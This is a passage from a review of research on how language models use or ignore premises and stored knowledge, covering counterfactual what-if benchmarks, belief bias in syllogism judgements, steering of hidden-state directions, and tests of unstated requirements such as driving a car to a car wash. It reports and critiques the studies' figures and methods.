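| Contradicts a stored fact | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly better |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, near 100% for GPT-5 | Better than before |

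The models without extra training were GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning version of GPT-5. They did well where stored knowledge alone gives the right answer, and badly where they had to combine it with the prompt. Ignoring the prompt may be part of the explanation, but not all of it. If a contradictory assumption reverses the right answer every time, a model that always ignored the assumption would score 0%. A score near 50% means the models followed the assumption about half the time, or guessed.

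Some of the items may also have been unclear. A language model generated the chains of events, and the prompt asked whether one event "logically" causes another. Someone could accept that rain makes deserts expand but still deny that it promotes cactus growth, reasoning that more desert gives cacti more room but doesn't make them grow better.

### The effect of further training

Extra training on 160 counterfactual examples with written explanations helped GPT-4o use new information, but made little difference when the assumption contradicted a stored fact. The training lowered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions with an irrelevant assumption.

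Developers usually train public models to be factually accurate, which could make them resist false premises. To remove this influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial world of invented entities with random links between them. The models learned every link, and training continued until they could combine two links they had never seen combined. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain the models' later failures in this experiment.

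The researchers then trained these models on questions with counterfactual premises, split equally among the three kinds in the table about Paris and New York. The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, which correctly answers questions like the one about Paris and Italy. But they never did well when the premise was irrelevant, so they had not learned when a premise matters.

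Yamin and colleagues largely ruled out the explanation that further training made the model forget what it knew. They trained the same kind of model to write out both links before its answer, a task that doesn't conflict with stored facts, and it reached 100% accuracy. Including counterfactual questions in the first stage of training worked much better than adding them later. Accuracy on the worst of the three kinds of question then approached 100%, and did so sooner when a special token marked the counterfactual ones.

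The small models erred by following the premise too readily, while the commercial models erred mostly by not following it readily enough. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to training for factual accuracy. That is plausible, but they did not compare a commercial model before and after such training.

### Where the inference breaks down

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, split the task into stages to see which one fails. They use the example of a student from a low-income family who has no tutor, studies five hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. What would the score have been with a tutor? Tutoring affects the score directly and also through study time, so the calculation has two parts:

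M′ = f(x′, z)

Y′ = g(x′, M′, z)

Here x′ is the changed cause (having a tutor), z is the background held fixed (family income), M′ is the new study time (nine hours in the example), and Y′ is the new score (85). Calculating Y′ from the old study time would leave out part of the effect.

Yang and colleagues tested five models on 11 sets of questions involving text, images, mathematics and code. In four stages, a model had to identify the causes and effects in a description, say which affects which, identify what the counterfactual question changes, and infer the new intermediate step and outcome. At each stage, the researchers gave the models the right answers from the earlier stages, so mistakes could not accumulate.

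Models were good at saying which event affects which, with scores mostly above 90, and generally good at identifying the change. They did worse at finding the intermediate step and at inferring the new outcome. The scores below are GPT-4o's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model leaves out right items or adds wrong ones:

| What GPT-4o had to give | What-if questions in text | Running computer code |
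|---|---|---|
| Actual cause | 92.5 | 68.9 |
| Actual intermediate step | 78.5 | 57.8 |
| Actual outcome | 86.3 | 64.3 |
| Intermediate step after the change | 85.7 | 64.4 |
| Outcome after the change | 80.3 | 57.6 |

A false premise lowered GPT-4o's score for the outcome by only 6 or 7 points, even though the model had to infer the outcome instead of finding it in the description. It did worse at naming the actual intermediate step than the counterfactual one, perhaps because it had more information by the time it was asked for the counterfactual step. In these tests, it mainly struggled to supply steps that the text left out, whether or not the premise was true. That difficulty can be explained without assuming that the model relied on habit or lacked a fact.

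Some of the scoring was strict, however. For a runner who collapses during a marathon, the expected intermediate step was dehydration, and Yang and colleagues counted "overexertion" as an error.

Lin and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. The model answers a question, answers it again with something changed, and answers a third time after the prompt reverses the change. The first and third answers should agree. But they would also agree if the model ignored both changes. In the standard version, the model writes all three answers in one response, so it could copy the first answer as its third.

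### Rewriting a story around one change

Raghavan and colleagues made the task more natural by asking models to rewrite 2,377 short stories as if one event had been different. In one story, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked to have the surgeon recommend physiotherapy instead, Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture. In another, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear after a drive with classical music. One night the professor drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked to add the music, Gemini 3.1 Pro also made the sky clear.

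Both models wrote a story out of events that usually occur together, when they should have changed only what the new event would cause. This kind of error was common across the models, and generally more common than failing to change a real consequence.

The three leading models averaged 53.94% accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55.70%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.71% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.42%. A much smaller model, Gemma 27B, reached 48.48%. Accuracy hardly varied between subjects such as medicine, engineering and everyday behaviour, so Raghavan and colleagues infer that a lack of specialist knowledge is not the main cause of the errors. This is reasonable, because a model that lacked medical knowledge should do worse on medical stories than on everyday ones.

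The low scores partly reflect how the test defines a right answer. In one story, steel with too much carbon becomes brittle and breaks. When asked to rewrite the story as if the steel had not broken, Claude lowered the carbon content. In the answer key, the steel still has too much carbon and is still brittle, but it doesn't break. That follows Pearl's rule, but a person making this request might well want a story that explains why the steel survived.

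In another item, the premise is that a gymnast holds a position on the rings for three minutes. According to the answer key, her successful dismount and the cheering should change, because nobody can hold the position for that long. Gemini accepted the premise and had her finish the routine to wild applause. The judge marked this as wrong, penalising the model for taking an impossible premise too far, although the prompt doesn't specify which physical limits still apply.

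Three expert raters also disagreed about the answers and were unanimous on only 65 of 100 rewrites. Claude Opus 4.7, which graded the whole test, was stricter. The reported agreement figures imply that a majority of the raters accepted 67 of the 100 rewrites, while Claude accepted 48. If Claude erred at the same rates across the whole test, an average of 54% by its standard would be about 70% by the raters' standard. That would still leave many failures, but the estimate is rough because the 100 rewrites came from a single model.

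### Open questions about other worlds

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a test of 220 questions that have no fixed answer. The questions cover science, history and society, and one asks what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Models answer in prose. GPT-5.4 then breaks each answer into causal links and checks whether the answer's own text supports them. It also grades the whole answer against a list of requirements written for that question. The final score is the average of the two results.

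Wang and colleagues also looked for recurring faults in answers that scored below 60, including premise drift and causal gaps. In premise drift, an answer departs from the counterfactual premise, for instance by reverting to real-world facts. A causal gap is a missing or unsupported step between the premise and a claimed consequence.

| Model | Final score | Weak answers with premise drift | Weak answers with a causal gap |
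|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

Premise drift, which resembles ignoring the context, was much less common than causal gaps in every model. If strong answers seldom drift, its share among all answers is even lower.

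A causal gap is harder to interpret because the grader judges what an answer explains, not whether its claims are true. A model may therefore lose marks for leaving out a mechanism it has learned. One question was what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. The sample answer covered pilot shortages, public controversy and the later women's movement. It received 3 out of 10 on one requirement because it didn't explain how the United States would have come to allow women to fly in combat, which wasn't part of the question.

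The same six models did far better on questions with short answers. They scored 90–93% on IfQA, a 2023 set of questions with counterfactual premises, and 77–86% on CounterBench. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) built CounterBench from formal rules about things with nonsensical names, so stored facts can't supply an answer or contradict the premise. The IfQA result suggests that leading models can usually combine a counterfactual premise with stored facts when the reasoning takes few steps. This evidence is limited because IfQA's answers may have been in the models' training data.

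### Policies with surprising effects

Some true findings are surprising. For example, when Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had measured. The effects of 13 policies matched common expectations, those of 21 contradicted them, and those of 6 were ones on which reasonable people might disagree. Five kinds of prompt, each repeated ten times, gave 8,000 trials in total.

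For 26 of the policies, the models had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. Their accuracy was 68.2% for expected effects and 69% for surprising ones. The other 14 policies came with a yes-or-no question, and the models got 98.7% of those right. But the correct answer was "no" for all 14, so a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%.

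When the models reasoned step by step, their accuracy on the 26 directional questions rose by 26.7 percentage points for expected effects but by only 13.8 points, from 70% to 83.8%, for surprising ones. The study concludes that models have learned the relevant findings but that intuition keeps them from reasoning with that knowledge.

The study used each finding's citation count as a proxy for whether the models knew it, rather than testing their knowledge directly. It found no relation between citation count and accuracy (p = 0.84), which is consistent with the models knowing nearly all the findings or very few of them. The study could also easily have missed a real relation, because it had only 40 cases, all chosen for their prominence.

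Missing knowledge can also explain why the effect of reasoning differs. A model that had never learned what happened at the daycare centres could still reason that fines discourage lateness. This approach gives the right answer only when a policy works as expected.

The wording creates a further difficulty, because every directional question is about the world without the policy. Fines increased lateness at the daycare centres, so the right answer is that lateness would have decreased without the fines. Models gave this answer in only 39% of trials. Somebody will answer "increase" if they wrongly think that fines deter lateness, or if they remember the finding but forget to reverse it. Asking the models directly what the fines had done would separate these two errors.

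### Telling the causes apart

The question about Paris and Spain suggests a more general test. A researcher could first ask a model which language people speak in Spain, then place an invented city in Spain and ask what its people speak, and finally do the same with Paris. The invented city requires the same inference as Paris, but the model has no stored answer about it that conflicts with the premise.

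| Spain's language | Invented city in Spain | Paris in Spain | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Missing knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Failure to combine the premise with a stored fact |
| Right | Right | Wrong, "French" | Habit |

The results of Yamin and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. Models were at least 90% accurate when the assumption agreed with their stored facts, so they had much of the relevant knowledge. Accuracy fell to 60–75% with the assumption about Timmy and his vegetables, which is odd but contradicts no well-known fact. This drop suggests that models have trouble combining the prompt with stored knowledge. Accuracy fell further, to about 50%, when the assumption contradicted a stored fact, which suggests reliance on habit. Extra training recovered most of the first loss but little of the second, so habit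 seems harder to remove. The comparison is imperfect because the questions in each group were about different events.

Premise drift and the vanishing fracture also seem to come from habit, since both replace the requested situation with a more usual one. The small models' failure with irrelevant premises is the clearest case of a failure to combine, because the researchers knew those models had learned every fact involved. Missing knowledge is the explanation with the least support in these experiments, mainly because most of the facts a model has to keep are very common. It remains a serious possibility for the policy findings, which are more specialised and which nobody asked the models to state.

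## Logical validity against believability

Missing knowledge could explain the models' errors about policies, but a logic test can rule out that explanation, because deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises requires no facts about the world.

### A test that requires no facts

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All A are B; all C are A; therefore all C are B." It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. Validity depends only on the form of the argument, so this one is valid whatever the letters stand for, even if a premise is false. A conclusion is believable if it is true in the real world. Validity and believability can vary independently, as in these examples from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025):

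| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so anyone who judged only the form would give both the same answer. A content effect, which psychologists also call belief bias, is a change in judgements of validity caused by how believable the conclusion is.

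As with the cocktail and the bartender, missing world knowledge cannot produce this effect. Nothing would lead a model to treat "whales walk" differently from "robins have feathers" unless it had stored either the facts or associations between the words.

A model may instead rely on believability because it lacks logical ability. We can use the earlier formula for two-choice tests to estimate k, which here is how often logic decides the answer. The matching items are those where belief supports the logical answer (the robins and the mice), and the lure items are those where belief conflicts with it (the whales and the roses).

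### People and older models

People show a strong content effect. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with five models that are now old: Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2. They wrote new items for three tasks:

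- Complete a comparison. If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are bigger than seas.
- Judge whether a syllogism is valid.
- Choose which two of four cards to turn over to check a rule, a puzzle called the Wason selection task.

People and models were nearly always right about the comparisons, and believability had no significant effect on their accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models did better when belief supported the logical answer. The main error was to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable. The statistical results in an earlier version of the study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), imply these accuracies for three of the models:

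| Model | Belief supports logic | Belief conflicts with logic | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 0.19 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 0.13 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 0.42 |

Each accuracy comes from 48 items, so k is uncertain by almost 0.2 in either direction. For Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M, k is barely distinguishable from zero. These two models clearly relied on believability, but their scores give little sign of any logical ability that believability could have overridden. But when Chinchilla had to pick the right conclusion from a list of all the possible ones, it did far better than chance and showed less bias. It therefore seems to have had some logical ability that the question about validity did not reveal.

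In the card task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. More people get it right when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The models also did better with realistic rules, although for two of them the advantage was only marginally significant. The card task is weaker evidence of interference from belief, because a rule about letters and numbers doesn't contradict any prior belief.

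People showed a belief bias similar to the models' even though they knew the relevant facts, which confirms that the bias is not a sign of ignorance about the world. People and models may still make the mistake for different reasons. The larger models beat the people on the card task, and their wrong choices followed a different pattern. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) also found the larger PaLM 2 models more logical than people, but their answers still depended on the order of the terms, which affects neither validity nor believability.

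### Asking first whether the conclusion is true

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, looked for the effect in a wider range of arguments. They built CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 items that use nine rules of inference and nested categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. They tested 11 models on it and on five existing datasets, telling them to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

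In one example, the first premise was that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. The second was that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles, but a small DeepSeek-R1 model answered that there are no such cars. When the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles", the same reasoning led to the true conclusion that some vehicles are not cars, and the model answered correctly.

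Across valid arguments in all six datasets, accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it contradicted it. Averaging the published results for the 11 models shows how much the 14-point gap varied:

| Dataset | Agrees | Contradicts | Gap | Gap after asking about truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 95.7% | 68.5% | 27.3 | 10.9 |
| LogicBench (several kinds of logic) | 81.5% | 63.7% | 17.9 | 0.7 |
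| FOLIO (longer passages) | 88.5% | 73.1% | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| KNOT, implicit conflict | 32.3% | 19.1% | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6% | 71.3% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| KNOT, explicit conflict | 58.9% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The syllogisms and CounterLogic provide the best evidence, because the researchers controlled which conclusions were true. For the other four datasets, they relied on the models' judgements of truth, and the two groups of items may have differed in difficulty. The gap on CounterLogic is small on average but exceeds 30 points for two rules that involve negation, one of which is "p or q; not p; therefore q". If all nine rules count equally, models must have done slightly better on the other seven when the conclusion contradicted what they knew.

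As a neutral comparison, Joishy and colleagues replaced the terms in syllogisms with random strings. Models were less accurate on these than on believable syllogisms, but more accurate than on unbelievable ones. Believable content therefore helped the models, and unbelievable content hurt them. If unbelievable arguments were hard only because they are unfamiliar, the random strings should have been at least as hard.

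The last column of the table comes from a method called Flag & Reason. The model first judges whether the conclusion is factually correct and then, in a second prompt in the same conversation, whether it follows from the premises. Joishy and colleagues report that the method halved the average gap to 7 points (the per-model results average closer to 8) and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. On syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 99.8%.

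The first question contains no information about logic, so the models cannot have learned a rule of inference from it. Joishy and colleagues conclude that models can reason but fail to suppress what they know, and that acknowledging the conflict helps them set that knowledge aside. But the gap covers only valid arguments, for which the right answer is "yes". A model that only became more likely to say "yes" would also have improved, particularly on the unbelievable conclusions, where it had the most room to improve.

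This seems to account for much of the gain on CounterLogic. Averaged over the 11 models, accuracy on valid arguments rose from 73.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy on all arguments rose only from 82.6% to 83.6%. Since half the arguments are invalid, accuracy on those must have fallen from about 92% to 88%. For the syllogisms, overall accuracy equals the average of the two valid groups, so the syllogisms seem to include no invalid arguments. GPT-4o's near-perfect score on them is therefore weak evidence that it got better at distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones.

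The method also made some models worse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 91.7% to 76.1% on the unbelievable syllogisms. When Joishy and colleagues put both questions in a single prompt, the average gain disappeared. They take this as evidence that the model has to acknowledge the conflict in a separate step. Replacing the first question with an irrelevant one, such as whether the conclusion mentions an animal, would test whether the gain comes from judging truth or just from the extra turn.

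### Validity and truth inside the model

If believability influences judgements of validity, a model may represent the two in similar ways. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tested this on ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the study, "plausible" means true in the real world. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether their conclusions were true.

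As in the work on modal difference vectors, the researchers found directions by subtracting hidden states, here averages taken just before each answer. The validity direction runs from arguments the model called invalid to those it called valid, and the truth direction from statements it called false to those it called true. They measured how closely the two directions align by their cosine similarity:

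cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the projection sum described earlier, and dividing by the lengths of the two directions makes the result depend only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two models the study describes in most detail, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, the similarity was 0.48–0.64. The validity direction was much less similar (−0.17 to 0.13) to the directions for two unrelated judgements, whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another.

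The alignment also predicted the size of the content effect, measured from 0 (no effect) to 1 (believability alone determines the answer). Across 57 model-prompt combinations, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the effect (p = 0.017).

The method may explain part of this relationship, because the researchers grouped arguments by the model's answers rather than by their actual validity. Qwen2.5 32B's error rates imply that about 67% of the arguments it called valid had true conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Its validity direction would therefore include some difference between true and false conclusions even if the model represented validity and truth separately. This imbalance would be larger in a model with a larger content effect.

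That cannot be the whole explanation, because when the models reasoned step by step, the content effect fell sharply but the alignment did not change significantly (p = 0.625). A possible reason is that "valid" and "true" are both words of approval. The directions worked best in late layers, where a model is close to producing its answer, so they may partly represent a general tendency towards approving answers. Repeating the experiment with arbitrary answer labels, such as A and B, would help test this.

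Steering provided causal evidence that the representations of truth and validity overlap enough for one to change judgements of the other. In every model except Qwen3 4B, adding or subtracting the truth direction while the model judged validity reversed more than 75% of its answers at one or more layers, and the validity direction had a similar effect on judgements of truth. In Qwen3 4B, steering reversed about half the answers. However, a direction that represents general approval would have the same effect.

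The researchers then tried to separate the two. They subtracted the average hidden state during the truth task from the average during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5 32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072. The published figures also allow a comparison with step-by-step reasoning:

| Qwen2.5 32B | Belief supports logic | Belief conflicts with logic | k |
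|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 99% | 64% | 0.63 |
| Direct answer with added vector | About 86% | About 79% | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 99% | 90% | 0.89 |

The added vector removed most of the bias but hardly changed how often logic decided the answer (k). The model gained on items where validity and believability conflicted roughly what it lost on the others. If belief had been overriding correct inferences, removing its influence should have raised k. A better explanation for this model is that it often had not worked out whether the argument was valid by the time it answered, and believability decided those cases. The vector may also have damaged some logical processing, which would hide a gain in k.

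The result for Qwen3 14B suggests the opposite. Its content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and its accuracy reportedly rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, which would be a large rise in k. But the study's main results give exactly the same 96.70% for this model with step-by-step reasoning, so the figure may be an error. For both models, the researchers also chose the layer after seeing which layer gave the best results, which makes the method look somewhat more effective than it would be on new data.

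Other research has traced the components that carry out syllogistic reasoning. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that models learn reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with world knowledge. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), beliefs enter through additional attention heads, which move information between tokens. These findings are better evidence of interference than the added vector, because they identify a logical mechanism that beliefs can disturb.

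### Why believability may be a useful cue

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two origins for the content effect. Models may copy reasoning errors from human-written text, or they may learn to use believability because it helps them predict mostly believable text. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* proposes a more specific version of the second idea, that models seldom see a valid argument for something false because most valid arguments in written text have true premises and therefore true conclusions.

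If so, a true conclusion is evidence that an argument is valid. By Bayes' rule:

odds(valid | true conclusion) = odds(valid) × P(true conclusion | valid) / P(true conclusion | invalid)

Suppose 90% of valid arguments in the training text have true conclusions, compared with 60% of invalid ones (the figures are invented). A model that initially gives an argument a 50% chance of being valid should raise that to 60% if the conclusion is true and lower it to 20% if the conclusion is false. If the model were already 99% sure from the argument's form that it was valid, a false conclusion would lower that only to about 96%.

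Believability affects a model's answer most when the model is uncertain about the logic. This would explain why the content effect is small on easy comparisons and larger on syllogisms, and why it shrinks when models reason before answering. In a balanced test, valid and invalid arguments have true conclusions equally often, so believability doesn't help a model judge validity.

### Models that reason before answering

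Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect in all ten Qwen and Gemma models except Qwen3 32B, where the effect was already small and stayed at about 0.06. The effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without step-by-step reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it.

Training a model to reason seems to help even more. In the experiments by Joishy and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.8% on valid syllogisms with believable conclusions and 65.9% on those with unbelievable ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B, which DeepSeek made by training that model on examples of written reasoning, scored 98.6% and 97.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7% on both. All the models had instructions to explain their reasoning, so the difference between the two Llama models comes from training.

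Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which can all reason before answering, were less than 2 percentage points more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity than when the two conflicted. They got at least 98% of the conflicting items right, so there was little bias to detect.

The study also reports a gap of 28 points for the reasoning model Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, but this probably isn't belief bias. Half the syllogisms use nonsense words, and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 items where belief supposedly supports logic are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 where it conflicts. A model that called every argument invalid would show a gap of 52 points without considering the content. Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted only 42.8% of valid arguments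 and almost no invalid ones. If it accepted arguments at these rates regardless of believability, the gap would be about 30 points, close to the reported 28.

Results from 2026 are less favourable to prompted reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to think step by step often showed the same bias as when they answered directly, even though the prompt told them to ignore whether the statements were realistic. In one case, a model treated the fact that birds are not cows as relevant to the argument's validity. The study prompted models to reason and limited responses to 512 tokens, so it does not contradict the better results from models trained to reason at length.

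*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a different approach, in which a language model translates the argument into formal logic and a separate theorem-proving program decides whether it is valid. The program uses no knowledge of the argument's subject matter, but the language model could still mistranslate the argument.

Success on syllogisms may not extend to other arguments. Only 64 pairs of premises are possible, and 27 of them lead to a valid conclusion, so a model could learn every pattern. The vocabulary is also narrow, since CounterLogic and the study of internal directions each use ten sets of nested categories, and both include Labradors, dogs and canines. On FOLIO's longer passages, o3-mini still scored higher when it judged the conclusion true (90.9%) than when it did not (76.1%). This gap may come partly from differences in difficulty, but it is a reason not to assume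 that a model without belief bias on syllogisms will show none on other arguments.

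## Everyday choices with an unstated requirement

Practical advice, unlike logical validity, depends on facts about the world, but researchers can choose facts so common that a model is unlikely to lack them. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes how a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four said to walk, overlooking that the car had to be at the car wash.

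The car wash question seems to be a good test of knowledge that models have but don't use, since training text surely contains many descriptions of cars going through car washes. But it is still an assumption that models have this knowledge, because people rarely write that walking to a car wash would leave the car dirty.

### Distance against the requirement

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the requirement affects the decision. They asked seven open models about 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the log-probabilities of the two answers, without letting the models reason first:

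score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car.

For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, distance should not change the answer, because the car has to be there whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres. If the requirement governed the decision, the curve would be flat and below zero at every distance. Instead, the car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower:

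| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, first distance favouring driving | Car wash, first distance favouring driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | None | 3 km |
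| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive" for coffee and about 130 times for the car wash. The need for the car therefore cut the odds of "walk" by a factor of more than 30, but "walk" was still much more likely than "drive".

Even a model that always took the car to the car wash might favour driving more strongly at 10 kilometres, because a long distance is a further reason to drive. A sloping curve is therefore not a mistake in itself. GPT-OSS-120B's curve also sloped, although the model already preferred driving at 10 metres. The other six models went wrong because their curves started above zero.

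The lower position of the car-wash curve is also weak evidence that the model knows about car washes. The words "car" and "drive" often occur together, so mentioning a car could make "drive" more likely even if the model had learned nothing about them.

Requirements influenced the models' choices more when the user had to get a large purchase home. Four of the six models tested on this favoured a workable way to transport it at every distance from 50 metres to 50 kilometres, so a short distance does not outweigh every requirement.

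### Removing the requirement

*BrainBench* includes a question about whether to walk or drive to the return lot when returning a rental car. A model that answers "drive" may not have considered that the car has to be at the lot, because it might recommend driving for any errand. *BrainBench* can't detect this because it scores each question in isolation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues first addressed the problem with the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Its 500 prompts set a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against an unstated requirement of one of five kinds:

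| Kind of requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is unfit to drive |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres |
| Procedure | The shop is closed |

Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 84.2% on the basic prompts with a requirement and 73.9% on rewritten versions without it. The lower score suggests models often acted on requirements that did not apply. But the rewrites changed more than the requirement. In one, the user goes to the car wash to pick up a gift card instead of washing a car. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, so the wording could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

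HOB also varied the strength of the cue in 19 scenarios. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, to 84.3% with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away. Reliance on surface plausibility predicts this increase. But many people would drive two miles anyway, so a model can answer the weak-cue version correctly without considering the requirement.

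The researchers then built CORE-100, a contrastive benchmark of 100 pairs that differ by one small edit. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp. The buyer needs a vehicle to get the couch home because it is too heavy to carry, but can carry the lamp. The two versions in each pair differ in length by no more than two words. At least four of five human raters had to prefer one option when the requirement was present and the other when it was absent.

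The test excluded 41 of 141 candidate scenarios. One of those excluded wrongly assumed that household bleach is unsuitable for a swimming pool, and another that jewellers don't replace watch batteries, although many do. A model could have lost marks on either scenario for using correct knowledge.

### Selectivity

CORE-100 measures selectivity, which is how much more often a model makes the cautious choice when the requirement applies than when it does not:

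selectivity = P(cautious choice | requirement) − P(cautious choice | no requirement)

The cautious choice is the one the requirement calls for, such as taking a vehicle. A model that makes this choice whenever it is necessary and never otherwise has a selectivity of 100 percentage points. A model that always makes it scores 100% on questions with a requirement but has a selectivity of zero. Selectivity has the same form as k in the earlier formula for two-choice tests.

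In July 2026, the researchers put each prompt to ten models seven times:

| | Cautious, requirement applies | Cautious, no requirement | Selectivity (points) | Cautious, presence requirements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 84.3 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 | 100% |
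| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 81.6 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 79.5 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 71.4 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 65.2 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 63.7 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it would get full marks on an ordinary test. But it also made the cautious choice in 18.4% of its answers when there was no requirement, so its selectivity was 81.6 points. Judged by its most frequent answer to each prompt, it changed its choice in 81 pairs and was cautious in both versions of the other 19.

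GPT-5.4 changed its choice between versions in only 63 pairs. It erred by choosing the cautious option in both versions of 29 pairs and the tempting option in both versions of 8. It did better than GPT-OSS-120B on questions where a requirement applied but had lower selectivity, so a test with only those questions would rank GPT-5.4 above GPT-OSS-120B.

The raters' selectivity somewhat overestimates that of people in general, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the items. DeepSeek V4 Pro's slight lead over the raters therefore, if anything, understates its lead over people in general.

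### Applying requirements too often and missing the car

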